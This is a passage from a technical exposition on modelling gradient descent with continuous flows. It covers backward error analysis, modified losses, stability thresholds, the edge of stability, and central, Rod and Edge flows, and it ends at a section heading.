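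In a quadratic bowl, the correction raises the curvature from h to h + ηh²/2, so the corrected flow descends faster, as gradient descent does. It also reproduces the slow drift that gradient descent causes in quantities gradient flow conserves. In the two-weight network with loss ½(xy − 1)², the corrected flow shrinks x² − y² at the relative rate η(xy − 1)². Over one step, this agrees to leading order with Hofmann's exact factor for gradient descent, 1 − η²(xy − 1)².

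The correction vanishes wherever the gradient does, and every local minimum of f is also a local minimum of f̃. Barrett and Dherin point out that the penalty therefore doesn't help gradient descent escape a local minimum. The penalty does change the path, and when many minima are connected, this can change which one training reaches.

### Higher orders

Miyagawa gives a recursion for all the corrections. Write g for ∇f and the full equation as

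dθ/dt = −(g + ηξ₀ + η²ξ₁ + η³ξ₂ + …).

Let Ξ₀ = g and Ξ_k = ξ_{k−1}, and let D_k be the derivative in the direction Ξ_k. Then

ξ_α = Σ_{i=2}^{α+2} ((−1)^i / i!) Σ D_{k₁} ⋯ D_{k_{i−1}} Ξ_{k_i},

where the inner sum runs over all non-negative whole numbers k₁, …, k_i that add up to α − i + 2. The index i counts the terms of the Taylor series, and the formula makes all the terms after the first cancel, one power of η at a time.

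For α = 0, the only term is ½D₀Ξ₀ = ½Hg, the correction we already have. For α = 1, the terms with i = 2 give ½(ξ₀·∇)g + ½(g·∇)ξ₀, and the term with i = 3 gives −⅓(g·∇)ξ₀. Adding them,

ξ₁ = ½(ξ₀·∇)g + ⅙(g·∇)ξ₀ = ⅓H²g + (1/12)(∇H[g])g,

where ∇H[g] is the rate at which the Hessian changes as the weights move along g. With n corrections, the error of one step is of order η^{n+2}.

Unlike ξ₀, ξ₁ is generally not the gradient of any function. A gradient field must have a symmetric matrix of partial derivatives, and for ξ₁ this requires H and ∇H[g] to commute. In the two-weight network, they do not commute wherever xy ≠ 1 and x² ≠ y². So beyond the first correction, the modified equation is usually not the gradient flow of any modified loss. Barrett and Dherin's formula for the higher terms assumes that every correction is a gradient, so Miyagawa's is safer.

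Each additional order needs one more derivative of the loss. The product H∇f is practical to compute because differentiating twice by backpropagation gives it without building the Hessian. The term ξ₁ needs third derivatives, and Miyagawa left it out of the experiments because of the memory it would take. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests building the next term from Jacobian-vector products of the earlier ones, which takes less memory because it never stores a full matrix. The computing time still grows with each order, and simulating the corrected flow requires evaluating these terms many times for every step of gradient descent.

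### A check on the bowl

For f = ½θ² with θ starting at 1, the corrections change only the rate of decay. The table compares the resulting flows at t = 1 with gradient descent, which reaches 0.3487 for η = 0.1.

| Equation | Rate | Value at t = 1 | Error, η = 0.1 | Error, η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 1 | 0.3679 | 0.019 | 0.0094 |
| One correction | 1.05 | 0.3499 | 0.0013 | 0.00031 |
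| Two corrections | 1.0533 | 0.3488 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

Halving the step size divides the error by about 2 for the original flow, 4 with one correction and 8 with two. The corrections also help in long runs. At t = 5 with η = 0.1, gradient descent is 24% below the original flow but only 1.8% below the flow with one correction.

Here we can also find the exact equation. With curvature h, each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηh, so the iterates lie on a curve that decays at the rate

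−ln(1 − ηh)/η = h(1 + ηh/2 + (ηh)²/3 + …).

*Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) uses the same logarithm to introduce the method. The logarithm's series reproduces Miyagawa's corrections term by term, and in a quadratic bowl it converges only when ηh is below 1.

This limit comes from gradient descent itself. At ηh = 1, a single step lands on the minimum, which a smooth flow never reaches in finite time. When ηh is between 1 and 2, gradient descent still converges but jumps from one side of the minimum to the other. Regis and Chewi note that no first-order differential equation can pass through such iterates.

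Adding corrections then makes the match worse. At ηh = 1.5, gradient descent halves the distance to the minimum at every step. The original flow multiplies the distance by 0.22, the flow with one correction by 0.07, and each further correction lowers the factor again. Describing steps this large requires a different kind of flow. Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2023) propose one in *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability*.

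On the inverted bowl f = −½θ², where errors grow, the corrections work just as well. With η = 0.1, the error at t = 1 falls from 0.125 to 0.008 with one correction and to 0.0006 with two. By t = 10, the original flow is 60% ahead of gradient descent, and the flow with one correction is 3% behind it.

### Why the series may not converge

On the double well f = ¼(x² − 1)², no smooth differential equation can reproduce gradient descent everywhere, however small the step size η. One step from x = √(1 + 1/η), which is about 3.32 for η = 0.1, lands exactly on x = 0, the local maximum between the wells. The gradient is zero there, so a smooth flow that passes through the iterates would have to stay at 0 if it started there, and so it could not reach 0 from another point in finite time.

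As η shrinks, this point moves away from the wells, so it need not affect a run that starts near one of them. The series can still diverge near the wells, because the corrections involve ever higher derivatives of the loss. The nth derivative of a smooth function can grow as fast as n!, and the nested products in the recursion add to this growth.

In a rough model, the jth correction, including its power of η, has size (jη/s)^j, where s is a time scale that depends on the loss. These terms shrink until j reaches about s/(2.7η), and then they grow without limit. The best we can do is stop at the smallest term, which is about e^{−s/(2.7η)}. If s is 27 times the step size, the smallest term is the tenth, at about 0.00005. If we halve the step size, the smallest term is the twentieth, at about 2 × 10^{−9}.

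Barrett and Dherin cite a theorem of this kind by Ernst Hairer and Christian Lubich. Suppose the gradient is analytic (equal to its own Taylor series near each point) and bounded by M within a distance R of the starting weights. Then for every step size below CR/M, where C depends only on the numerical method, some truncation of the series stays exponentially close to the steps. Barrett and Dherin do not calculate this limit for a neural network, but they infer from their experiments that much of the range of step sizes used in deep learning falls below it.

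*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) also notes that backward error analysis assumes an analytic gradient. ReLU networks violate this assumption at every kink, and corrections computed from the derivatives on one side of a kink cannot remove the error of a step that crosses it.

### Correcting the equation or solving it more accurately

A better numerical solver can't replace the corrections, because it approximates gradient flow more closely, and the flow itself differs from gradient descent. For example, a Runge–Kutta method applied to dθ/dt = −θ at η = 0.1 gives almost exactly 0.3679 at t = 1, which is still 0.019 away from the gradient descent value. Backward error analysis reduces this gap by changing the differential equation so that its solution follows gradient descent more closely.

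To simulate the corrected equation, we also need steps much smaller than η. Ordinary gradient descent on the modified loss with the same η = 0.1 multiplies the weight by 0.895 at each step and ends at 0.330, about as far below the original run as the uncorrected flow is above it. This happens because the modified loss already includes the effect of finite steps, and taking steps of size η adds that effect again.

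Subtracting the correction from the loss makes gradient descent match the original gradient flow more closely. Gradient descent on f − (η/4)‖∇f‖² follows the gradient flow of f with an error of order η². On a quadratic loss, this method is the same as Lakoba's modified Euler method.

### Experiments with the modified loss

Barrett and Dherin's most direct test uses a network with two weights, a and b, and the loss ½(ab − 0.6)². Starting from a = 2.8 and b = 3.5 with η = 0.025, gradient descent stayed closer to the flow on the modified loss than to the flow on the original loss. The original flow ends near (0.28, 2.12), the modified flow near (0.29, 2.05) and gradient descent near (0.30, 2.02), so the correction removes about 70% of the final gap. A substantial part remains because the sharpness at the start is 29, so η times the sharpness is 0.73. With η = 0.18, gradient descent jumped back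 and forth across the curve of minima, and the modified loss no longer described its path.

On real networks, they tested the theory's prediction that larger steps lead training to places with smaller gradients. They trained five-layer ReLU networks on MNIST with six widths, from 50 to 1,600 units per layer, and seven step sizes, from 0.0005 to 0.5. They measured each network that fitted the training data perfectly at its point of highest test accuracy. Networks trained with larger steps had a smaller mean squared gradient and higher test accuracy. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern for step sizes from 0.005 to 0.2.

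This is much weaker evidence than the two-weight test, because it doesn't compare the networks' weights with the solution of the modified equation. Large steps could lead to small gradients for other reasons. Barrett and Dherin found similar results after equal numbers of steps and after equal training times, which rules out some explanations based on when training stopped. But the networks used ReLU, and the derivation doesn't hold at its kinks.

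They also found that larger networks had smaller mean squared gradients, and they express the strength of the penalty as ηm/4, where m is the number of weights. The factor m appears because they use the mean squared gradient. It cancels in the modified loss, leaving a penalty of (η/4)‖∇f‖², so the theory by itself does not imply that larger networks have a stronger penalty.

Barrett and Dherin also added a gradient penalty to the loss explicitly, which raised ResNet-18's test accuracy by more than 12%. A gradient penalty can evidently help a network generalize, but the experiment doesn't measure how much the built-in penalty contributes at ordinary step sizes.

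Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, measured the coefficient η/4. They trained networks of the same depth and widths with tanh in place of ReLU, because their method needs second derivatives. From each trained network they took five steps of full gradient descent and compared each step with an accurate simulation of gradient flow over the same time. They estimated the coefficient by fitting the gaps to multiples of H∇f. They describe the comparison with η/4 as a check on their estimator, not as independent proof that the penalty explains test accuracy. For small steps, the agreement follows from the Taylor expansion.

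### Weight decay and long runs

Miyagawa tested the first correction on the MNIST network described earlier and found that it reduced the gap between the flow and gradient descent. With the correction, Miyagawa's condition also allows a larger step size, because the limit scales as (ε/k)^{1/3} instead of (ε/k)^{1/2} for tolerance ε and k steps. On the bowl with ε = 0.01 and k = 1,000, the limit rises from 0.0045 to 0.031. The conditions with and without the correction both ignore how existing errors grow or shrink.

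A more precise test used the network's last layer, which feeds into a softmax. Adding the same number to all of this layer's weights doesn't change the loss, so the gradient doesn't affect their average and only weight decay does. With weight decay λ, gradient flow predicts that the average shrinks at a rate of ηλ per step, and the first correction raises this to ηλ + η²λ²/2.

For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, these rates are 0.001 and 0.0010005, and Miyagawa measured 0.00100050035. Five other combinations of η and λ, with rates down to one in a million, agreed with the corrected prediction just as closely. But this is an easy test, because each step multiplies the average by exactly 1 − ηλ whatever the network learns. The experiment therefore repeats the bowl example, with a correction of at most 0.05%.

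The correction matters far more for the network's second layer, whose squared length N grows a little with each gradient step, as described earlier, while weight decay shrinks it. Let c be the size of the gradient after rescaling the layer to length 1. Since rescaling this layer leaves the loss unchanged, the actual gradient has size c/√N, and the three descriptions of N are:

- Gradient flow: dN/dt = −2λN.
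- Gradient descent: N → (1 − ηλ)²N + η²c²/N.
- Flow with one correction: dN/dt = −(2λ + ηλ²)N + ηc²/N.

Under gradient flow, the layer shrinks to zero. Under gradient descent, the growth from the steps balances the decay, and N settles near c√(η/(2λ)). The corrected flow has the same limit to leading order. Miyagawa assumes here that N and c both converge, and N has a positive limit only if c does.

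Once the layer has settled, each step turns its weights by an angle of about √(2ηλ), which is 0.8 degrees when η and λ are both 0.01. Earlier work had derived this angle and the limit of N directly from the discrete steps. Gradient flow can't reproduce the angle, because in its limit the weights have length zero and therefore no direction.

This example shows why we can't treat small steps and long times as independent limits. With λ = 0.01, c = 1 and an initial length of 1, gradient descent approaches the flow at any fixed time as η goes to zero, with an error of order η. But if we fix η and let the run continue, the flow's length goes to zero while gradient descent's settles at 0.84 for η = 0.01, 0.27 for η = 0.0001 and 0.084 for η = 10^{−6}.

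The final gap still shrinks with η, but only as η^{1/4}, so making it ten times smaller takes steps 10,000 times smaller. The ratio of the two lengths approaches 1 as η goes to zero at a fixed time, but grows without bound as time goes to infinity at a fixed η. One correction fixes this by adding the growth term ηc²/N, which is tiny in each step but dominates once N is small.

### Recent uses, and other optimizers

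Recent work uses the modified loss mostly to predict which of many equally good solutions training will find. *Learning the identity* applies it to stochastic gradient descent by calculating the penalty for each random batch and averaging, which gives the term (η/4)E‖∇f_B‖², where f_B is the loss on batch B. This term isn't zero at a minimum of the full loss, because the gradients of individual batches are nonzero there.

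In the paper's simplest case, a network with two weights learns to copy its input from noisy examples. Every pair of weights whose product is 1 is equally good, and the averaged penalty is smallest when both weights are 1 or both are −1. Training went to one of these two points. This prediction can be confirmed exactly, because each step multiplies the difference of the squared weights by a factor that is below 1 when the step is small. For larger linear networks, the paper finds that the predicted solutions closely match trained ones, but it doesn't prove that training converges to them.

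*Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* interprets the same penalty as a measure of how far training is from being reversible. Gradient flow run forward and then backward returns exactly to its start. One gradient descent step followed by one uphill step, using the gradient at the new point, misses the start by about η²H∇f, twice the local truncation error. On the bowl with η = 0.1, these steps go from 1 to 0.9 and back to 0.99. The paper shows that this and two other measures of irreversibility agree with the penalty to leading order in η. In its experiments, the differences between the four quantities grew with the step size.

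The penalty depends on the algorithm as well as the loss. For the implicit Euler scheme, the same calculation gives f − (η/4)‖∇f‖², so the penalty has the opposite sign from gradient descent's. *Implicit Bias of the JKO Scheme* (2025) applies a similar analysis to a related scheme for flows of probability distributions. For gradient descent with momentum, *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent* (2025) finds that the higher-order modified equations are in general not gradient flows, even when training uses the full gradient.

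Many practitioners train with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) derives Adam's first correction and finds that it involves a quantity close to the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, instead of the squared norm. Depending on the settings and the stage of training, the correction can penalize this quantity or hinder its reduction, and the paper describes hindering as the typical case. Results about the penalty (η/4)‖∇f‖² therefore do not apply to networks trained with Adam.

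## When is the step too large for gradient flow to describe training?

A step can be too large for accuracy or for stability. The error grows gradually with the step size, so halving the step roughly halves the error. Stability fails at a threshold, above which every step amplifies small deviations that gradient flow would shrink, and the gap between gradient descent and gradient flow soon exceeds any chosen tolerance.

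### Three regimes on a quadratic

On the quadratic f = ½hθ², one step of gradient descent multiplies the weight θ by 1 − ηh, while gradient flow over time η multiplies it by e^{−ηh}.

| ηh | Gradient descent | Flow | Behavior of gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | Smooth decay |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.61 | Smooth decay |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.22 | Decay, changing sides at every step |
| 1.9 | −0.9 | 0.15 | Slow decay, changing sides |
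| 2.1 | −1.1 | 0.12 | Growing oscillation |

Between ηh = 1 and ηh = 2, gradient descent converges by jumping back and forth across the minimum, which is impossible for a real flow in one dimension. Above 2, the jumps grow and gradient descent diverges, while the flow still converges, and does so faster as h grows. With many weights, gradient descent acts as a separate one-dimensional problem along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so a single eigenvalue above 2/η makes it diverge from almost every starting point. These results are proved for quadratics.

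A step can be far too large for gradient flow to be accurate in one direction, yet the gap between gradient descent and the flow can still become small. Take f = ½(190x² + y²) with η = 0.01 and a start at x = y = 1. Each step of gradient descent multiplies x by −0.9, so x is −0.9 after the first step, while the flow has it at 0.15. After 100 steps, x is only about 0.00003, and y is 0.3660 under gradient descent and 0.3679 under the flow, so the total gap is about 0.002. If the curvature in x is 210 instead of 190, each step multiplies x by −1.1, and x reaches about 13,800 after 100 steps.

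Gradient descent can stay close to the flow with ηh well above 1, where h is the curvature, as long as the weights have already settled in the sharp directions. This is why a run usually leaves the flow when the sharpness reaches 2/η, even though the correction series from backward error analysis stops converging at 1/η.

Momentum, which carries a fraction β of the previous step into the next one, changes the threshold. Cohen and colleagues prove that on quadratics it becomes (2 + 2β)/η for Polyak momentum and (2 + 2β)/(η(1 + 2β)) for Nesterov momentum. With β = 0.9, the thresholds are 3.8/η and about 1.36/η.

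### Sharpness rises until it meets the threshold

The initial sharpness isn't enough to choose a step size that stays stable, because sharpness tends to rise during training, which is called progressive sharpening. Cohen and colleagues (2021) trained a tanh network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using η = 2/600 so that the sharpness would never reach the threshold. With squared loss, the sharpness rose throughout training apart from a brief dip at the start. With cross-entropy loss, it rose and then fell near the end, because that loss has a small second derivative once the network separates the classes by a wide margin.

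The effect was weaker in wide networks, in shallow networks and on easy tasks. It is an observed pattern, and Regis and Chewi still listed its cause as unexplained in 2026.

When Cohen and colleagues plotted sharpness against training time, the curves for different step sizes coincided until each reached 2/η for its step size η. This suggests a rule based on S_0, the sharpness at the start, and S_max, the largest sharpness along the flow. If η is below 2/S_max, gradient descent follows the flow to the end of training. If η is between 2/S_max and 2/S_0, it follows the flow until the sharpness reaches 2/η and leaves it shortly afterwards.

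In their experiments, the rule held for the smooth networks described earlier and for three standard image classifiers, a ResNet and two VGG networks, even though all three use ReLU. It failed for a Transformer trained on text and for a deep linear network. Kinks can't explain the failure on the deep linear network, which has none. One possible explanation is the saddle at zero, where small early errors grow, as they did in the three-weight network.

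Theory doesn't explain the successes either. In the paper that introduced central flows, Cohen and colleagues point out that exponential bounds like Elkabetz and Cohen's are far too pessimistic in practice.

In the 2021 experiments at η = 0.01, once the sharpness crossed the threshold of 200, the weights began to oscillate along the top eigenvector of the Hessian with growing amplitude, as the quadratic calculation predicts. For about 200 steps the oscillation was too small to stop the loss from falling, and then the loss spiked. After that, the loss kept falling over the long run, with frequent short rises, instead of diverging as it would on a quadratic, and the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the *edge of stability*.

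In another run, they trained at η = 2/200 until the sharpness settled near 200, then cut the step size to 2/300. The sharpness immediately started to climb again and stopped only at the new threshold of 300, so the larger step size had been limiting it.

### The cost of staying on the flow

In the same study, the sharpness of a VGG network with batch normalization rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2227.6 along the simulated gradient flow on the full CIFAR-10 training set. Gradient descent would therefore need η below about 0.0009 to follow the flow all the way. The flow reached 99% training accuracy at t = 14.91, so this would take at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, gradient descent finished in 329 steps, about 50 times fewer. The threshold at that step size is 12.5, so the run could follow the flow only until the sharpness had doubled.

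The step size was 178 times larger but reduced the number of steps only by a factor of 50, because 329 steps of 0.16 add up to a training time of 52.6, about 3.5 times as long as the flow took. Leaving the flow reduced the progress made per unit of training time, and the central flow, derived below, explains at least part of this slowdown.

One compromise is to shrink the step as the sharpness S grows. Cohen and colleagues tried η = 1/S, recomputed as S changed, and the loss fell at every step. This schedule did much worse than a fixed step of 1/S_0, where S_0 is the initial sharpness, even though the fixed step often made the loss rise.

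### Why training does not diverge

The explanation came from Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee in 2023, who expanded the loss to third order instead of second. Suppose that gradient descent oscillates around a center c along the top eigenvector u, so that the current weights are c + xu. Cohen and colleagues expand the gradient there as

∇f(c + xu) = ∇f(c) + xSu + ½x²∇S + O(x³),

where S is the sharpness at c and ∇S is its gradient with respect to the weights. The term xSu multiplies x by 1 − ηS at each step and so causes the oscillation. It changes sign whenever x does, and over two steps it nearly cancels. The term ½x²∇S has the same sign on both sides of the valley, so it accumulates. Each gradient step therefore includes a small step of size ½ηx² down the gradient of the *sharpness*.

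When the sharpness S passes 2/η, the oscillation grows until it pushes the sharpness back below the threshold. The oscillation then shrinks, progressive sharpening raises the sharpness again, and the cycle repeats. A quadratic loss has constant sharpness (∇S = 0), so if its sharpness exceeds 2/η, the oscillation cannot lower it and gradient descent diverges.

Two weights are enough to show the effect. Let f = ½yx² − μy, with a small μ > 0. The curvature in the x direction is y, and the term −μy makes it rise. One step of gradient descent gives

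x → (1 − ηy)x and y → y + η(μ − ½x²).

Gradient flow along the valley floor x = 0 increases y forever. Gradient descent can instead stay at y = 2/η, with x alternating between √(2μ) and −√(2μ) at every step. With η = 0.3 and μ = 0.01, that is y = 6.67 and x = ±0.14. In a run that starts near these values, y and the magnitude of x oscillate around them about once every 150 steps.

In this example the circles slowly widen. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) adds the terms ½ζx³ and −μx to the loss and calculates that the circles shrink if ζ² > 2/9 and widen otherwise. In real networks the circles shrink as long as only one eigenvalue is at the threshold.

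When a second eigenvalue reaches the stability threshold, the fluctuations grow again and persist, as they did in Berthier's test on a small network with η = 0.03. A steady oscillation along one line would have to keep both eigenvalues and the coupling between their eigenvectors fixed at the same time. In general, no single line does this, so the direction of the oscillation has to keep changing.

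### The central flow

The individual oscillations are hard to predict, but only their average strength has a lasting effect on the path. This is the idea behind the central flow of Cohen and colleagues. We can derive it for one unstable direction by averaging the expanded gradient over many steps. The average of x is zero, so the oscillation term drops out. If σ² is the average of x², the center moves according to

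dc/dt = −∇f(c) − ½σ²∇S(c).

The unknown σ² follows from the observation that the sharpness stays near 2/η. By the chain rule, the sharpness changes at the rate

dS/dt = −∇S·∇f − ½σ²‖∇S‖².

The first term is progressive sharpening, and the second is the pushback from the oscillation. They cancel when

σ² = −2(∇S·∇f)/‖∇S‖².

In the two-weight example, ∇f on the valley floor is −μ in the y direction and ∇S is 1, so σ² = 2μ, which matches the squared oscillation we found above.

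If we substitute σ² into the equation for c, the result is gradient flow with the component along ∇S removed:

dc/dt = −∇f + (∇f·∇S/‖∇S‖²)∇S.

So the center moves along the boundary of the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. If the ordinary flow would lower the sharpness, σ² is zero and the center follows gradient flow again. When several eigenvalues are at 2/η, a covariance matrix Σ replaces σ². Σ must be confined to the span of the critical eigenvectors and stop every critical eigenvalue from rising further. Finding it requires solving a small optimization problem at each moment.

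Along this flow the loss changes at the rate −‖∇f‖² + (∇f·∇S)²/‖∇S‖². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this rate is never positive, so the loss never rises. The loss also never falls faster than it would under gradient flow from the same point, which is consistent with the extra training time that the VGG run needed. Cohen and colleagues prove both results for any number of critical eigenvalues. The results apply to gradient descent only as far as the central flow describes it.

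The iterates themselves lie on the valley walls, where the loss is higher than at the center. Since the curvature across the valley is 2/η, the average loss along gradient descent is about

f(c) + ½ × (2/η) × σ² = f(c) + σ²/η.

With several unstable directions, σ² becomes the sum of the variances. The formula separates a training curve into the steady progress of the center and a contribution from the oscillation. In the two-weight example, the oscillation contributes 0.02/0.3, or about 0.07.

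To test the central flow, Cohen and colleagues trained a vision transformer on a subset of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01. The sharpness reached 2/η = 200 around step 2,900, and a second Hessian eigenvalue reached it around step 3,600. Gradient descent stayed close to the central flow but kept moving further from gradient flow. The predicted variances also matched the smoothed size of the measured oscillations, and other architectures gave similar results.

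The central flow matches gradient descent least well just after the crossing. It starts reducing the sharpness at once, but gradient descent does so only when its oscillation has grown, so gradient flow is the better match for a while. The central flow also becomes less accurate as η increases. On some problems, higher-order terms make it slightly mispredict Σ, and the error accumulates. Large spikes in the loss can make it inaccurate too, and both problems are more common with cross-entropy than with squared loss.

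### A limit that leads to the central flow

The averaging argument is informal and does not establish whether gradient descent converges to the central flow in any limit. Taking η to zero on a fixed loss does not give such a limit, because the threshold 2/η then grows beyond the sharpness and gradient descent converges to ordinary gradient flow.

Berthier takes a different limit, in which the step size η stays fixed and μ goes to zero in the loss g + μh. Here g is a valley with many minima and h is a gentle slope along it. Dividing the loss by μ and multiplying the step size by μ leaves the iterates unchanged, so this is equivalent to shrinking the steps while the valley walls get steeper in the same proportion. The step size times the sharpness therefore stays fixed. The limit is gradient flow on h along the valley floor, restricted to the part where the sharpness of g is at most 2/η.

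The dynamics have three separate timescales in this limit. The oscillation changes sign at every step, the self-stabilization cycle takes on the order of 1/√μ steps, and the drift along the valley takes on the order of 1/μ steps. σ² is the squared amplitude of the oscillation averaged over one cycle, which is what "average over many steps" means in the derivation.

Berthier's method matches powers of μ without bounding the remainder, and he describes the results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence. The closest result to a theorem is from Damian and his coauthors (2023), who prove that, under certain conditions, gradient descent with one unstable eigenvalue follows gradient descent constrained to the stable region.

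The prediction fails if h has no slope across the valley. In that case, x becomes exponentially small while the sharpness is below the threshold. After the crossing, x takes a long time to grow back, and meanwhile the sharpness climbs far past 2/η. In Berthier's run with η = 0.3 and μ = 0.03, the eventual oscillation was so large that the run diverged. He conjectures that the central flow holds only if there is some small disturbance across the valley, such as noise or numerical error.

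### Flows that keep the oscillation

The central flow averages over the cycles, so it can't show the sharpness overshooting. Other flows keep more of the detail.

The principal flow of Rosca and colleagues describes the iterates themselves. It rescales the gradient separately along each eigenvector u_i of the Hessian, with eigenvalue h_i:

dθ/dt = Σ_i [ln(1 − ηh_i)/(ηh_i)] (u_i·∇f) u_i.

The formula sums every term of the correction series that involves only first and second derivatives. It is exact on quadratics at every step size. Above ηh = 1 it takes the logarithm of a negative number, so the weights move through the complex plane. With ηh = 1.5 and a starting weight of 1, the flow goes around the minimum at 0, reaching 0.71i halfway through the first step and −0.5 at the end.

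The principal flow drops terms that contain third and higher derivatives, which matter most at the edge of stability. Rosca and colleagues found that it models neural network training better than gradient flow, with or without a single correction term, but Cohen and colleagues report that it can't follow gradient descent at the edge of stability over the long run.

Rod Flow, which Regis and Chewi proposed in February 2026, treats two consecutive iterates as the ends of a rod. The ends swap places at every step, but the rod's midpoint and length change smoothly. The midpoint moves according to the average of the gradients at the two ends, plus a first-order correction. The length grows with the squared gradients at the ends and otherwise decays.

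Regis and Chewi prove that on a quadratic the rod shrinks when the sharpness is below 2/η and grows when it is above. On the quartic ½Sθ² − ¼Qθ⁴, with S above 2/η, the rod settles at a half-length of √((S − 2/η)/Q). Gradient descent oscillates with exactly this amplitude. For example, with S = 22, Q = 4 and η = 0.1, it jumps between 0.707 and −0.707.

They also tested Rod Flow on a small fully connected network, a small convolutional network and a small Transformer. Rod Flow and the central flow stayed orders of magnitude closer to gradient descent than gradient flow did. Rod Flow was more accurate than the central flow on the convolutional network and somewhat less accurate on the other two. But they started all the flows only after 20,000 to 27,000 steps of gradient descent, when the oscillation was already steady.

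That choice hid a flaw. When Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, started Rod Flow at the beginning of training, its sharpness drifted past 2/η, as it does under gradient flow. Before the oscillation begins, the gradient at the ends of the rod is mostly the ordinary downhill gradient, so the rod's growth barely depends on its length and doesn't become exponential when the sharpness crosses 2/η.

Marion's Edge Flow tracks the center c, the direction u and the amplitude x of the oscillation:

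- dc/dt = −½[∇f(c + xu) + ∇f(c − xu)]
- du/dt = 2(H − (uᵀHu)I)u
- dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

The second equation turns u toward the top eigenvector, and the third makes the oscillation grow exactly when the sharpness is above 2/η. If x starts at zero, it stays there and the system reduces to gradient flow.

The amplitude equation is accurate only near the threshold. Over one step it multiplies x by e^{ηS−2}, while gradient descent on a quadratic multiplies the size of the oscillation by |1 − ηS|. At ηS = 2.1 the two factors are 1.105 and 1.1, but at ηS = 0.5 they are 0.22 and 0.5.

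Marion compared Edge Flow with gradient descent on three architectures and two losses, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Edge Flow tracked the loss and the sharpness, including the overshoot and damped oscillation after the first crossing, which the central flow leaves out. On the one network where Marion also ran the central flow, the two flows were closer to each other than either was to gradient descent.

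Edge Flow reproduced the loss spikes when Marion used one solver step per gradient step, but they nearly vanished with eight, so the spikes seem to come from the finite steps of the center. On a small network at η = 0.4, gradient descent diverged within a few steps, while Edge Flow with four solver steps trained normally, so the flow describes gradient descent poorly at that step size. Marion leaves a rigorous error analysis to future work.

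In November 2026, Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, corrected their own flow. The new version replaces the total gradient at the ends of the rod with half the *difference* between the two gradients, which removes the downhill part. If δ is the vector from the middle of the rod to one end, then

dδ/dt = ½[∇f(c + δ) − ∇f(c − δ)] − (2/η)δ.

For a short rod, the right-hand side is about (H − 2/η)δ, so the rod grows along any eigenvector with curvature above 2/η. In their experiments, this version follows gradient descent both during and after the crossing. They also show that averaging it over the self-stabilization cycles gives the central flow.

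The equations predict the timing of the crossing correctly only if δ is kept from shrinking below a small floor. In the stable phase, both the exact equations and gradient descent in exact arithmetic would shrink the oscillation almost to nothing. In single precision, rounding errors keep it at around 10^{−8}, so it grows back sooner. The time at which a real run leaves gradient flow therefore depends partly on the precision of its arithmetic.

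| Flow | What sets the size of the oscillation | Computing cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | The complex path of the weights | Eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the Hessian | Proved exact on quadratics; loses the long-run path at the edge |
| Central | The condition that sharpness stays at or below 2/η | 122 to 296 ms per step in one timing test, rising with the number of critical eigenvalues | Informal derivation; accurate on many networks |
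| Rod, original | Squared gradients at the rod's ends | About 17 to 19 ms per step in the same test; 4 to 6 times gradient descent | Threshold proved on quadratics; fails at the first crossing |
| Rod, corrected | Difference between the gradients at the ends | Two gradients per solver step | Tracks every phase of training in experiments |
| Edge | Sharpness minus 2/η | Two gradients and one Hessian-vector product per solver step, about 3 times gradient descent | Informal derivation; tracked six small training setups |

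All these results are for gradient descent on the full training loss. Cohen and colleagues found that with random batches, the sharpness doesn't always settle at a fixed value, let alone one predictable from the step size. Larger steps and smaller batches lead training to regions of lower sharpness, so stochastic gradient descent can depart from the gradient flow path well before the sharpness reaches 2/η.

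## What do the error bounds guarantee about the final loss?

The bounds so far limit the distance between two sets of weights, but people train networks to reach a low loss. A Taylor expansion of the loss turns a bound on that distance into a bound on the difference in loss.

### From weights to loss

Suppose that gradient descent is within ε of the flow at time t, and that β bounds the size of the Hessian within ε of θ(t). Then

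f(θ_k) ≤ f(θ(t)) + ‖∇f(θ(t))‖ε + ½βε².

The middle term fades as the flow converges. If the flow's loss is δ above the minimum, and β also holds a little way beyond the tube, the gradient has norm at most √(2βδ). The loss of gradient descent is then above the minimum by at most

(√δ + ε√(β/2))².

For example, with β = 48, if the flow's loss is within 0.005 of the minimum and the weight error is 0.006, the bound on gradient descent's loss gap is about 0.01. If the flow has converged completely, the weight error enters the bound only as its square.

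Tsiolis and colleagues use this conversion for their multiclass classifier, where the gradient norm is at most 1. Their weight bound of ½LηT becomes a bound of ½LηT + ⅛L³η²T² on the extra loss, which is 0.051 for L = 1, η = 0.001 and T = 100. Whether this is small depends on the flow's loss at that point, so the largest step size they allow shrinks with that loss. Late in training the flow's loss falls as 1/t, and their theorem for random examples requires about 16 times as many steps when the target loss is halved.

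A guarantee of this kind requires more than small steps. The weight bound holds only up to some time T, so the flow must reach a low loss before then. The analysis of the flow may also hold only for a limited time. For Tsiolis and colleagues, that time is of order 1/σ, where σ is the noise in the inputs, and with enough noise it ends before the flow is guaranteed to have learned even the most common class. Bounding β and G near the flow's path also requires first working out where the flow goes.

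The flow must also reach a low loss, and numerical analysis can't show that it does. For example, if the flow on the two-weight loss ½(xy + 1)² starts at x = y = 1, it keeps x equal to y and converges to the saddle at the origin, where the loss is ½, although the minimum is 0. Gradient descent with small steps follows it to the same saddle. *Convergence of gradient flow for learning convolutional neural networks* (2026) proves that, with the square loss, the flow converges from any initial weights to a critical point, where the gradient is zero. That point can be a saddle, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the low loss that the conversion needs.

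### A complete guarantee for deep linear networks

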